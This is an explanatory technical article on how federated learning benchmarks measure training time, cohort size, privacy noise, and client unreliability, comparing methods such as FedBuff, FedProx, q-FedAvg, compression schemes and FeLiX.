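Asynchronous training avoids waiting for a whole cohort. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedBuff, the method behind Meta's asynchronous system. The server keeps a fixed number of clients training at once, called the *concurrency*. When one finishes, its update goes into a buffer and another client starts. Once the buffer holds $K$ updates, the server averages them into a new model and empties the buffer. A buffer size of $K=10$ worked well across the paper's tests. With $K=1$, FedBuff becomes ordinary asynchronous training, in which every update changes the model immediately (*Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, 2025).

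The drawback is *staleness*, which Huba and colleagues define as the number of new models the server produces between a client's download and its upload. In the example with 1% slow clients, a server with 100 clients training at once receives about 92 updates per minute and, with a buffer of 10, produces about nine new models. A fast client's update therefore has a staleness of about nine, and a slow client's has a staleness of about 92.

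Slow clients still supply 1% of the updates, matching their share of the population, because every client that starts eventually reports. Over-selection brings in 100 updates a minute, but it needs 130 phones and uses no updates from slow clients. Giving stale updates less weight, as Meta's server does, can bring the bias back by reducing slow clients' influence. A small client population can also bring it back. If only 100 clients exist and all of them train continuously, each fast client sends ten updates for every one from a slow client, and slow clients' share of updates falls to 0.1%. In a population of millions, a client that has just finished is unlikely to start again straight away.

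Nguyen and colleagues report that FedBuff was 3.3 times as efficient as synchronous training in tests that did not penalise the synchronous methods for waiting. Huba and colleagues found that when many clients trained at once in Meta's live system, FedBuff reached a target loss almost five times as fast as synchronous training, with about an eighth of the communication.

The results from Hard and colleagues are more mixed. On EMNIST and CIFAR-100, FedBuff processed its updates in about a third of the time FedAdam with over-selection needed, but its accuracy fluctuated from one model to the next. With the same speeds on EMNIST, FedBuff's median straggler accuracy was 61.2%, with a reported interval of 52.5% to 79.6% over ten runs, compared with 81.3% for FedAdam with over-selection. Averaging recent models and using an adaptive server step raised FedBuff's figure to 77.8%.

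The comparison reverses on EMNIST with a slow group. Plain FedBuff had a median straggler accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 55.8% for FedAdam with over-selection and 79.8% for FedAdam when it waited for all clients, which took more than nine times as long. The paper's summary that FedBuff had poor straggler accuracy understates this result, although the interval was again wide (65.2% to 88.5%).

Part of FedBuff's speed came from training on more clients at once. In the tests with the same speeds, it had 100 clients training at once on EMNIST, while over-selection started 60 per round. On CIFAR-100 the numbers were 60 and 24. On Stack Overflow, FedBuff had 100 clients to over-selection's 120 and took slightly longer than over-selection. A fair comparison of hours should state how many clients each method trains at once.

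The theory gives some reason to expect trouble with very slow clients. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes a maximum staleness, and one of the error terms grows with the square of that maximum. Larger buffers shrink this term because the server produces fewer versions while a client trains.

Asynchronous training also does little for clients that disappear partway through. A phone can save its progress and resume the next day, but *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* notes that the server cannot use the work until the phone returns, by which time the global model has changed. The paper's method, FeLiX, combines information about which clients are ready with weights based on how informative and how old each update is. In tests with recorded client availability, it reached the target accuracy up to 2.37 times as fast as existing synchronous and asynchronous methods.

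### How much work to give each client

Counting hours also helps show when giving clients more work per round stops being useful. Lai and colleagues trained an image classifier on OpenImage with FedYoGi, another variant of FedAvg with an adaptive server step, and varied the number of local steps, each on a batch of 32 examples.

| Local steps per round | Simulated hours of deployed training to converge | Hours the simulation took to run |
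|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 17 |
| 10 | 52 | 9 |
| 20 | 130 | 47 |

The latency formula shows why an intermediate number of steps works best. With the medians from Hard and colleagues, a client would need about 41 seconds for 1 step, 99 for 10 and 163 for 20. Going from 1 step to 10 makes each client's turn 2.4 times as long, so it saves time only if the number of rounds falls by more than that factor. A client that takes only 1 step spends most of its time on communication and overhead, so it is easy to improve on a single step.

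Longer rounds alone cannot explain the rise from 52 to 130 hours. Doubling the steps can at most double a client's time, since communication time stays the same, but the total grew by a factor of 2.5. If the mix of clients stayed the same, the run with 20 steps must have needed at least 25% more rounds. Clients' models drift further apart when they train longer on their own data, which may have slowed learning. The runs may also have ended at different accuracies, because Lai and colleagues report the time to converge rather than the time to reach a common target.

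FedScale estimates a client's time from computation and communication alone, and leaving out fixed overhead favours runs with many short rounds. If the one-step run took 2,000 rounds, an overhead of 20 seconds per round would add about 11 hours. The best number of steps therefore depends on the phones, the model and which delays the simulator includes, so 10 is not a general recommendation.

### Timings from real hardware

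Recent experiments on physical devices suggest that the formula is a useful start, but that its terms depend on each other more than it implies. *Beyond Assumptions* (Hayek, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) reports 150 experiments of 200 rounds each, most of them with up to six Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) that trained an image classifier over 5G, Wi-Fi or Ethernet. Dividing the same dataset among more devices gave each device fewer steps per round, so accuracy after a given number of rounds tended to fall. But each device also finished its computation sooner, while uploads over the shared 5G channel took longer, so the effect on accuracy after a given number of hours was less straightforward.

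Communication took up 27% of the round on 5G, 9% on Wi-Fi and 3% on Ethernet. FedScale calculates communication time by dividing model size by the client's bandwidth. Hayek and colleagues found that downloads took four times as long as expected from measured bandwidth on Wi-Fi and seven times as long on 5G, largely because devices competed for the same network. When other phones ran speed tests on the 5G network, average communication time rose from 3.67 to 6.56 seconds.

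The same competition affects which device finishes last. In 70% of the experiments, the device with the slowest computation came last in at least 95% of rounds. In the other 30%, devices that finished training at about the same time slowed each other's uploads, and the last device varied between rounds. Over-selection would therefore exclude the same client in almost every round in the first group of experiments, but different clients in the second. A simulator that draws each client's communication time independently cannot reproduce this competition. The experiments used six devices in one laboratory, so they can't show how common the competition is among phones spread across a country, where few phones in a cohort would share a mast.

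*FLEET* (2025) lets researchers study such effects without a radio laboratory. It sends real traffic through an emulated network and records computation and transfer times separately, which shows whether a slow link or a slow processor caused a long round. In a test with ten clients, background traffic changed how long rounds lasted. Heat is harder to emulate, and a constant time per example does not capture its effects. *Flotilla* reports that Raspberry Pis and similar boards often overheated or stopped responding during runs of several hours.

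For faster machines, *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* limits a modern graphics card so that it behaves like an older one. The emulator ranked real cards almost perfectly by speed (an average rank correlation of 0.976) and ran out of memory where they did. Its exact times were less reliable, and in one test a real card took 226 milliseconds per batch while its emulated version took 170.

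The researchers then ran Oort, the selection method that favours fast clients, with 40 emulated clients and compared the results with runs in which every client took the average time. Realistic differences in speed made training 5% longer on CIFAR-10 but 13% shorter when the clients fine-tuned a small language model. Both sets of runs lasted only about a dozen rounds, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the results suggest that a method's speed on one task may not apply to others.

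Papers on new methods increasingly report time-to-accuracy, but their clients often vary much less in speed than real phones do. *FedEL* (2025) measures it on ten Jetson boards, which are small computers with graphics processors, and in a simulation with 100 clients. The simulated clients have four speeds, and the slowest takes only four times as long as the fastest, whereas training times in Meta's population varied more than a hundredfold.

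*TALLOP* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts how much each client trains and how far it compresses its update. The paper reports both the accuracy at a fixed time limit, such as 20,000 seconds, and the time at which the model first reaches each of several accuracy targets. TALLOP was the fastest to reach most of the targets, but its advantage in final accuracy depended on the system configuration, so either measure alone would have been incomplete. Recording the first time a model reaches a target also favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates. FedBuff's accuracy varied so much between successive models that a single lucky evaluation could have made it seem to reach a target too early.

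## How small benchmarks understate gains from more clients

Clients that never fail make a benchmark's results look too good, but a simulator that can train only a few clients per round can make a method look worse than it would in deployment, even if every simulated client behaves realistically. This happens because an average of fewer updates is noisier. Google trains with hundreds or thousands of phones per round, while many published experiments use ten or twenty clients.

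### From 20 clients to 100

The best-known evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who trained ShuffleNet on OpenImage for 1,500 rounds, once with 20 clients per round and once with 100. Their graph shows higher accuracy with 100 clients. They describe the result as hundreds of clients outperforming tens, but the graph compares only those two sizes.

In a second test, Lai and colleagues tried to run FedYoGi with 100 clients per round in both FedScale and the older framework FedML, but FedML could handle only 30 in their set-up.

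| Final accuracy of FedYoGi | FedML, 30 clients per round | FedScale, 100 clients per round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage (photographs) | 70.1% | 74.3% | 4.2 points |
| Google Speech (spoken commands) | 59.8% | 63.1% | 3.3 points |

The OpenImage scores appear to be top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The 4.2-point difference is about as large as FedYoGi's advantage over plain FedAvg. With FedScale's usual 100 clients, FedYoGi reached 74.04% on OpenImage and FedAvg reached 70.27%. A researcher who ran FedYoGi with 30 clients and compared it with that FedAvg score would have seen no improvement.

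Neither test completely isolates the effect of cohort size. The second also changes the framework, and Lai and colleagues don't say whether FedScale's behaviour traces were switched on. If they were, they probably lowered FedScale's score, which would mean the larger cohort helped more than the table shows.

Larger cohorts also do more work per round. Over 1,500 rounds, a server that averages 20 updates per round uses 30,000 updates, and one that averages 100 uses 150,000. OpenImage has 13,771 clients, so each would take part about twice on average in the first case and 11 times in the second. Some of the gain may come from this extra training, which a small simulator could match by running for longer. Tuning may matter too, because small cohorts are noisy and often need smaller steps. Lai and colleagues probably did not tune the learning rate for each cohort size, since they give a single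 starting rate for all their image tasks.

### What averaging removes

Suppose client $k$ returns the update $u_k=g+e_k$, where $g$ is the average update across the population and $e_k$ is the client's own deviation from it. If the deviations are independent and have a typical size of $s$, then the average of $N$ updates is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}u_k=g+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e_k,$$

and the last term has a typical size of $s/\sqrt N$. Going from 20 clients to 100 shrinks this error by a factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and going from 30 to 100 shrinks it by 1.8.

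The benefit of adding clients depends on how $s/\sqrt N$ compares with $g$. If $s$ is ten times the size of $g$, the error is 3.2 times as large as $g$ with 10 clients, equal to it with 100 and a third of it with 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 clients turns a mostly random step into a useful one, while going from 100 to 1,000 improves a step that already pointed roughly the right way. A small cohort is enough when clients have similar data, but $s$ is large when their data differ widely, so the cohort must be larger.

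A larger cohort reduces only random error. In the earlier two-group example with equal arrival rates, going from 100 clients to 1,000 would cut the typical error in a single round from about 0.4 to 0.13. But with arrival rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the model settles at 2.5 instead of the correct 5 with either cohort, although it gets there more smoothly with the larger one.

### Noise added for privacy

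Cohort size matters even more when the system uses *differential privacy* to protect people's data. The system clips each client's update, which limits its length, and then adds enough random noise that the result depends very little on whether any one person took part.

Lai and colleagues tested a privacy method on OpenImage with a noise level of $\sigma=0.01$. Final accuracy fell by 12.8% with 30 clients per round and by 4.6% with 100, though they don't say whether these losses are relative or in percentage points. They conclude that a benchmark limited to 30 clients could make a workable privacy method appear to lose too much accuracy.

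How much a larger cohort should help depends on who adds the noise. Flower's *Differential Privacy* describes two designs. In central differential privacy, the server adds noise to the combined update, so clients have to trust it. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything. If the server adds noise of size $\sigma$ to the sum of $N$ client updates and then divides by $N$, the noise in the average is $\sigma/N$. If each client adds its own noise of size $\sigma$, these partly cancel and the noise in the average is $\sigma/\sqrt N$.

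In the table's example, $g$ has size 1, client differences and local noise each have size 10, and central noise has size 100.

| Clients per round | Error from client differences | Noise added by each client | Noise added once to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FedScale's paper does not state which design its test used. It cites earlier methods that add noise to a sum or an average, which suggests the central design. The accuracy loss was 2.8 times smaller with 100 clients than with 30. With the same increase in clients, central noise would shrink by a factor of 3.3 and local noise by 1.8. If the accuracy loss grows with the square of the noise, as it does near the optimum in simple problems, it would shrink by a factor of 11 with central noise and 3.3 with local noise. We don't know how accuracy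 responds to noise in this test, so the results fit either design.

The two runs also need not have protected people equally well. In a population of 10,000 clients trained for 1,000 rounds, each client takes part three times on average with a cohort of 30 and ten times with a cohort of 100. Every appearance gives an attacker who can see the successive models another chance to learn something about that client. If the server adds the same noise to the sum in both cases, the larger cohort has the weaker guarantee. By a standard approximation, which applies when each round samples a small share of clients and the noise is substantial, the privacy loss grows in proportion to

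$$\frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{\sqrt T}{z},$$

where $K$ is the population, $T$ the number of rounds and $z$ the ratio of the noise in the sum to the clipping limit. Going from 30 clients to 100 makes this 3.3 times as large. To restore the original guarantee, the server would have to add 3.3 times as much noise, and the average would then be as noisy as before.

Larger cohorts can still help at equal privacy because they reduce the error from client differences and may need fewer rounds. The approximation also fails when $z$ is small. The server needs a minimum amount of noise to hide even one appearance by a client, however rarely it selects that client, and a larger cohort spreads this noise over more updates. But FedScale holds $\sigma$ fixed in its comparison and gives neither a clipping limit nor a privacy budget, so its results cannot show how much accuracy a larger cohort gains at equal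 privacy. If $\sigma=0.01$ means a hundredth of the clipping limit, neither run had enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

A small simulator can account for privacy noise by scaling the noise down. TensorFlow's *Differential Privacy in TFF*, a tutorial, first trains models with 50 clients per round to find how much noise they tolerate. For the final model, it raises the noise in the sum and the number of clients in the same proportion. The noise in the average stays the same, so according to the tutorial, quality should change little beyond the effect of a smaller error from client sampling. By the same reasoning, if FedScale's noise was central, a test with 30 clients and $\sigma=0.003$ would have had as much privacy noise in its average as the test with 100 clients and $\sigma=0.01$, and only the error from client differences would still have been too large.

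### Where the gains run out

*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, is the most thorough study of cohort size. The researchers trained models on CIFAR-100, EMNIST, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow for 1,500 rounds, with cohorts of up to 800 clients. They drew clients uniformly at random and every selected client replied, so the results don't include the effects of unreliable phones.

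Going from 1 to 10 clients per round often helped a lot, but the benefit usually levelled off between 10 and 50 clients, even though 50 clients are 10% of the CIFAR-100 population and only about 0.015% of Stack Overflow's. This fits the averaging formula, in which the chance error depends on the number of clients sampled rather than on their share of a large population.

Charles and colleagues also explain part of the levelling off by measuring the updates themselves. With FedAvg, two clients' updates were on average almost at right angles to each other. If $N$ updates of length $a$ are exactly at right angles, the length of their average is

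$$\left\|\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k\right\|=\frac{\sqrt{N a^2}}{N}=\frac{a}{\sqrt N}.$$

A server with 800 clients therefore takes a step about a quarter as long as one with 50, and the measured lengths closely matched this prediction. The step shrinks mostly because averaging cancels the clients' individual deviations, but a server that keeps its old learning rate then takes smaller steps than it needs to. Adaptive methods such as FedAdam partly compensate by rescaling the step. FedYoGi also adapts its step, which may be one reason it still gained from going beyond 30 clients in Lai and colleagues' test.

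Raising the server's learning rate did not reliably help. Charles and colleagues had tuned the rate for 50 clients. When they raised it in proportion to cohort size, training collapsed on EMNIST with more than 100 clients. Raising it with the square root of cohort size avoided collapse, but helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Their results therefore describe what happens when a researcher enlarges the cohort and changes little else, and better-tuned large cohorts might gain more.

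Large cohorts also caused sudden training failures. On EMNIST, with learning rates tuned for 10 clients, Charles and colleagues counted a run as a catastrophic failure if training accuracy at least halved in a single round. None of the runs with 10 clients failed, but 80% of those with 800 did. A larger cohort is more likely to include a client whose data the current model fits very badly and whose update is enormous. Clipping the updates, which differential privacy also requires, prevented every failure.

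On the smaller datasets, large cohorts sometimes made models worse on new data. With FedAdam on CIFAR-100, cohorts of 50, 100, 200 and 400 reached about the same training accuracy, but the larger ones had lower test accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 500 clients, so a cohort of 400 is most of the population. Shakespeare, with 715 clients, had similar problems, while EMNIST (3,400) and Stack Overflow (342,477) did not. Small benchmarks can therefore also understate what large cohorts can do, because a researcher with enough computing power for 400 clients per round may have too few clients in the dataset to show how such a cohort would perform in a population of millions.

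Even where a larger cohort reduced the number of rounds, it used more data to reach the same accuracy. Going from 50 clients to 800 multiplies the work per round by 16, but the number of rounds fell by a much smaller factor. One compromise is to start with 50 clients and double the cohort every 300 rounds until it reaches 800. Over 1,500 rounds, this uses 465,000 client updates, compared with 1.2 million for a fixed cohort of 800. Charles and colleagues found that this schedule brought final accuracy closer to that of a large fixed cohort, while the data needed for a given accuracy stayed closer to that of a small one.

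Bonawitz and colleagues at Google had reported a similar pattern in live training. A few hundred phones per round were enough for most models, and beyond that each addition sped up learning by less. They saw this as a weakness of the algorithms, since many more phones were available than FedAvg could use efficiently. The limit is higher than the 10 to 50 clients in the simulations, perhaps because real users' data vary more. It is also consistent with Lai and colleagues' result, since a benchmark with 20 or 30 clients per round is well below it.

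Google's Japanese keyboard model later trained with 6,500 phones per round. Privacy noise is a likely reason for using so many, since central noise can keep shrinking in proportion to $N$ long after the differences between clients have averaged out. A benchmark with 100 clients may therefore be large enough for ordinary training but far too small to test private training.

### When most phones are slow

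Larger cohorts can make the trained model much worse if clients often miss the deadline. Abdelmoniem and colleagues varied the number of selected clients from 10 to 500 in the FLASH simulator. When clients were identical and always available, a larger cohort barely improved average accuracy. The same was true when clients differed only in availability, although results varied more between runs. When phones differed in speed and most were slow, larger cohorts severely reduced both accuracy and fairness, especially on the Shakespeare dataset.

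Abdelmoniem and colleagues blame overfitting from averaging over more data at once, together with a larger number of failed clients. But more failures need not matter if the share of clients that fail is unchanged. Their server's 80% rule is a more specific explanation, because the server keeps a much smaller share of rounds as the cohort grows. The earlier binomial formula gives that share for different cohort sizes.

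| Clients selected | Each client has an 85% chance of finishing | Each client has a 75% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 53% |
| 50 | 88% | 26% |
| 100 | 93% | 15% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.5% |

With 10 clients, the share that finishes in a round often exceeds the 80% threshold by chance, even when the average share is below it. With 500, the share is almost always close to its average, so the server keeps nearly every round if that average is above 80% and almost none if it is below. This would explain why large cohorts did so much harm in the runs with many slow phones and so little elsewhere. A server that averages whatever has arrived by the deadline would avoid this problem, but it would still be biased against slow phones, even with a larger cohort.

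The datasets were also small. Shakespeare had 1,129 clients in this study and Reddit had 813, so a cohort of 500 included 44% of the Shakespeare clients and 61% of the Reddit clients. Some of the damage on Shakespeare could be the loss of accuracy on new data that Charles and colleagues found with the play scripts, even when no clients failed.

Accuracy after a fixed number of rounds also leaves out the time spent waiting for slow clients. In the earlier example, where 1% of clients are slow and the server waits for everyone, rounds with 100 clients last about 3.5 times as long as rounds with 10. The larger cohort therefore saves time only if it cuts the number of rounds by more than that factor.

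### Whether simulators still limit cohort size

Lai and colleagues compared FedScale and FedML using particular versions of the software on particular machines. They had ten graphics processors, each with 12 gigabytes of memory. Training one client's copy of ShuffleNet took about 2.8 gigabytes, so each processor could hold four copies, for a total of 40 across the cluster.

The number of clients a simulator can train in each round depends partly on how it assigns them to hardware. *FedML Parrot* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2023) describes designs that need a separate device for every selected client, and lists an earlier version of FedML among them. If each client needs its own place in memory, Lai and colleagues' cluster can hold 30 clients but not 100. FedScale and Flower instead queue clients, and each processor trains them one after another. Queuing makes a simulated round take longer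 to compute but does not change the learning, and FedScale's virtual clock excludes the waiting from the estimated training time.

The limit of 30 clients was therefore specific to that set-up. In another of Lai and colleagues' tests, with 20 graphics processors and a different model and dataset, FedML did run 100 clients per round. These are the times to simulate one round, in minutes:

| Clients per round | FedScale | Flower 0.17 | FedML |
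|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 2.4 | Failed |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | Failed | Failed |

Flower could already run 1,000 clients per round, at about half FedScale's speed. Charles and colleagues had simulated 800 per round with TensorFlow Federated in 2021, using clusters of ordinary processors. Lai and colleagues' statement that most platforms supported only tens of clients was too broad even in 2022, and their own feature table lists both Flower and TensorFlow Federated as able to run at large scale. But scale was a real problem for FedML, which took 4.4 minutes per round with 100 clients. At that speed, 1,500 rounds would take more than four and a half days, compared with four hours in FedScale.

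FedML's developers responded with Parrot, a simulator in which each graphics processor trains several clients in turn, adds up their weighted updates and sends only the total to the server. With 1,000 selected clients on eight processors, the server receives eight messages instead of 1,000, and the average is the same. Parrot also estimates how long each client will take to simulate and divides the work so that the processors finish at about the same time. For methods that keep information on each client between rounds, it can store that information on disk rather than in memory.

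Tang and colleagues report that Parrot simulated more than 1,000 clients on 4 to 32 graphics processors. It ran 1.2 to 4 times as fast as FedScale and used 10 to 100 times less memory than FedML. Several of the researchers worked at FedML's company, so this comparison has the same weakness as FedScale's, because each team tested its own software against a rival's. Still, both teams agree that queuing clients on shared hardware removes the need for one device per client, and Flower still uses this approach.

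Software can now simulate more than 20 or 30 clients per round, but computing time still limits researchers. Google's Japanese training run used 6,500 clients per round for 3,000 rounds. Simulating that on those 20 graphics processors would take about 15 days at the speed FedScale reached with 10,000 clients. Newer hardware would shorten this and a larger model would lengthen it, and a careful comparison needs several such runs for every method. Many researchers use far fewer clients than the tools allow. In one of their 2026 experiments, Behfar and Mortier trained on ten simulated clients, which even the version of FedML tested in 2022 could handle.

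## Whether realistic conditions change which method looks best

A researcher choosing between methods needs a benchmark's ranking to be right, even if its scores are too high. Suppose method A beats method B by $g$ points with ideal clients, and realistic clients cost A $a$ points and B $b$ points. A's lead becomes

$$g-(a-b).$$

If method A leads method B by $g$ under idealised conditions, realistic conditions reverse their order only if A's score drops more than B's, by a margin greater than $g$. Conditions that do little harm can therefore erase a narrow lead, but a wide lead can survive even when both methods get much worse. The drop in FedAvg's score under recorded phone behaviour doesn't show whether the order changes, because that also depends on how much the other method's score drops.

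In the tests that add recorded phone behaviour, the gaps between methods mostly shrink, but the ranking mostly stays the same. Rankings can still reverse under some conditions. On EMNIST, for example, FedBuff overtook over-selection in straggler accuracy once one group of clients was slow.

### Giving more weight to clients with high losses

q-FedAvg is designed to make a model equally accurate for all clients. The server multiplies each client's update by that client's loss raised to the power $q$, then rescales the total. With $q=0$ the loss has no influence. A client with twice another's loss gets twice the weight with $q=1$ and 32 times the weight with $q=5$.

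Yang and colleagues compared q-FedAvg with FedAvg in their FLASH simulator. The variance here measures how much accuracy differs between clients, in units of 0.0001.

| Task and clients | Average accuracy, FedAvg | Average accuracy, q-FedAvg | Variance, FedAvg | Variance, q-FedAvg | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, ideal | 82.13% | 82.66% | 213 | 157 | 26.3% |
| FEMNIST, realistic | 81.22% | 81.24% | 203 | 159 | 21.7% |
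| M-Type, ideal | 8.15% | 7.78% | 19 | 17 | 10.5% |
| M-Type, realistic | 7.47% | 7.47% | 16.2 | 15.6 | 3.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that q-FedAvg is less effective at ensuring fairness with realistic clients, probably because it cannot correct the bias in which phones take part. That is plausible, but on FEMNIST, q-FedAvg's variance in accuracy across clients hardly changed. Its advantage shrank mainly because FedAvg's variance fell, as accuracy dropped for the clients FedAvg had served best. q-FedAvg raised the accuracy cutoff for the worst-served tenth of clients from 61.1% to 64.7%, both with and without realistic client behaviour.

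On FEMNIST, replacing ideal clients with realistic ones lowered average accuracy by 0.91 points for FedAvg and 1.42 points for q-FedAvg, which cut q-FedAvg's lead from 0.53 points to 0.02. On M-Type, q-FedAvg's average accuracy was 0.37 points below FedAvg's with ideal clients but no lower with realistic ones. q-FedAvg had the lower variance in every comparison, so realistic conditions would not have changed the choice of a researcher selecting for low variance.

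Abdelmoniem and colleagues tested q-FFL, the fairness objective behind q-FedAvg, on their five benchmarks with values of $q$ up to 5. It improved neither average accuracy nor Jain's fairness index over FedAvg in any setting, and large values of $q$ made both much worse, especially when phones differed in speed. Since q-FFL failed with ideal clients too, an idealised benchmark would also have given no reason to choose it over FedAvg.

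Part of the disagreement may come from how fairness is measured. On FEMNIST with ideal clients, the 26.3% reduction in variance raises Jain's index only from 0.969 to 0.978. That increase of less than 1% would be hard to see on a graph that also shows runs in which training collapsed.

### Accepting unfinished work

FedProx makes two changes to FedAvg. It accepts partial work from slow clients, and it has each client minimise

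$$F_k(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$$

instead of $F_k(w)$ alone. The added term pulls the client's model back towards the one it received, which limits how far clients drift apart when some train longer than others.

An idealised benchmark tests only FedProx's added term, because every client finishes on time and there is no partial work to accept. In FLASH, FedProx matched FedAvg on FEMNIST with ideal clients and fell slightly behind with realistic ones, although accepting partial work should help when phones differ in speed. On M-Type it was only slightly ahead, and realistic clients lowered its accuracy by 7.5%. Yang and colleagues found that only 51.3% of clients had taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy. Absent clients caused most of the accuracy loss in FLASH, and accepting partial work does not help when a phone never checks in.

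Abdelmoniem and colleagues tried values of FedProx's $\mu$ from 0.001 to 1 and found no improvement over FedAvg in any setting. Some values made training fail, although FedProx did no noticeable harm on CelebA. They suggest that slow and absent phones affect training mostly through the server's settings, such as its deadline, so a new algorithm may not be the most effective remedy.

### Sending less data

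Compression methods shrink the updates that clients send. Structured Updates restricts each update to a simpler mathematical form that takes fewer numbers to describe. Gradient Dropping leaves out small values, and SignSGD sends only whether each value is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues measured the hours of deployed training that each needed to converge:

| Task and method | Hours, ideal clients | Hours, realistic clients | Accuracy, ideal clients | Accuracy, realistic clients |
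|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, no compression | 5.56 | 5.96 | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| FEMNIST, Structured Updates | 5.23 | 5.56 | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| FEMNIST, Gradient Dropping | 7.17 | 7.98 | 82.2% | 81.5% |
| FEMNIST, SignSGD | 7.62 | 20.5 | 79.0% | 76.3% |
| M-Type, no compression | 0.54 | 1.23 | 9.86% | 9.28% |
| M-Type, Structured Updates | 0.53 | 1.59 | 9.93% | 9.08% |
| M-Type, Gradient Dropping | 5.34 | 4.29 | 8.09% | 8.27% |
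| M-Type, SignSGD | 1.45 | 3.93 | 10.4% | 9.55% |

With realistic clients, SignSGD on FEMNIST worsened most, from 1.4 to 3.4 times the uncompressed training time. Gradient Dropping on M-Type improved from 10 times to 3.5 times, mostly because uncompressed training took more than twice as long. That alone would have lowered the ratio to 4.3 if Gradient Dropping had still needed 5.34 hours. Gradient Dropping also became faster and slightly more accurate, which Yang and colleagues do not explain. Chance may have played a part, because a run that levels off early counts as fast when researchers measure time to convergence.

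Despite these swings, the ranking of the four options barely changed. Comparing each pair by time and by accuracy on both tasks gives 24 comparisons, and 22 have the same winner with ideal and realistic clients. Both reversals are on M-Type, where Structured Updates beat no compression by only 0.01 hours and 0.07 percentage points of accuracy with ideal clients, but did worse on both measures with realistic ones.

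Judging the methods only by data sent would have been a much larger mistake. SignSGD cuts an update to 3.1% of its size, yet it was slower than no compression on both tasks, even with ideal clients. Most phones in FLASH spent less than 30 seconds on downloads and uploads, compared with one to five minutes on training. If a phone trains for two minutes and communicates for 30 seconds, removing all communication saves only 20% of its time, and compressed updates may need more rounds. Compression can save more time on slower connections or with larger models.

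### A defence that works on artificial data

Lai and colleagues tested a defence against *backdoor attacks*, in which corrupted clients make the shared model malfunction in a way the attacker has chosen. The defence limits the size of updates by clipping them. In the test, the corrupted clients trained on OpenImage photographs with false labels. Earlier work had reported that clipping reduced such attacks without hurting overall accuracy on artificially divided datasets. In FedScale's more realistic setting, Lai and colleagues found that clipping could cause large drops in accuracy, though they give the size only in a graph.

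This result may be due more to the data than to the phones' behaviour. An honest client with unusual photographs also sends a large update, and clipping shrinks it along with the attacker's. The test does not separate the effects of realistic data, large cohorts and recorded phone behaviour, so it is weak evidence that unreliable clients change how effective a defence looks.

The best method varied with the dataset in another of Lai and colleagues' comparisons, which covered six combinations of model and dataset. FedYoGi won both tests on OpenImage photographs, by 3.8 and 4.9 points. FedAvg won on handwritten characters, product reviews and spoken commands, and FedProx won on Reddit. Developers who relied on a benchmark that tested only photographs could therefore choose the wrong method for a keyboard, even if the benchmark simulated phones perfectly.

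### Methods built for unreliable clients

Some methods consider speed or availability when choosing clients, so their advantage should depend heavily on client behaviour. *Oort* (2021) favours fast clients with useful data, but raises the scores of clients it has not used for a while. *REFL* (2023) predicts when clients will be available, gives priority to those that are available less often, and accepts some late updates.

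The most detailed recent comparison comes from *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn*, published in July 2026, which tested its own method, *FeLiX*, against both. Besides reporting whether they can train, clients in FeLiX report whether they can at least evaluate a model. Evaluation takes up to 20 times less time than training, so the server uses it to refresh its estimates of which clients have useful data. When an update arrives, its weight is

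$$\sigma\,\alpha(T)+(1-\sigma)\,\beta(L),$$

where $\alpha$ falls as the update's staleness $T$ rises, $\beta$ rises with the client's loss $L$, and $\sigma$ sets the balance. A late update from a client that the model serves badly can thus keep much of its influence.

The FeLiX team timed how long each method took to reach 70% accuracy. They used 300 simulated clients for CIFAR-10 and 100 for recognising spoken commands, with very uneven data. The methods did not all have the same information:

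| Method | How it trains | What the server knows about availability |
|---|---|---|
| Oort | In rounds | Nothing |
| Oort with an oracle | In rounds | The whole trace, in advance |
| Asynchronous Oort | Without rounds | Nothing |
| Asynchronous Oort with an oracle | Without rounds | The whole trace, in advance |
| REFL | In rounds, with some late updates | Predictions from a model tuned on the trace |
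| FeLiX | Without rounds | What clients report as their status changes |

FeLiX was fastest throughout, but the size of its lead depended on the opponent as well as the clients:

| Task and availability | Opponent | FeLiX's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic, 100% available | Asynchronous Oort, no information | 1.26 times |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic, 90% available | Asynchronous Oort, no information | 2.37 times |
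| CIFAR-10, synthetic, 50% available | Asynchronous Oort, no information | More than 4 times |
| CIFAR-10, recorded, about 10–22% available | Oort with an oracle, and REFL | 1.76 times |
| Spoken commands, recorded, about 10–22% available | Oort with an oracle, and REFL | About 1.45 times |

The paper's headline figure of 2.37 comes from the synthetic test with 90% availability, although the abstract mentions it alongside realistic traces. Conditions in the recorded trace were much harsher, but FeLiX's lead was smaller there because the methods it was compared with had better information.

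In the synthetic tests, asynchronous Oort with an oracle for client availability took about eight hours at every level of availability, while methods without that information went from about eight hours to more than 24 as availability fell. Most of the growth in FeLiX's lead therefore reflects the time lost by choosing clients without knowing which are available. At 100% availability an oracle adds no information, so FeLiX's 1.26-fold lead there must come from its other features. FeLiX would still have ranked first in an idealised benchmark, but asynchronous Oort would have performed equally well with and without the oracle.

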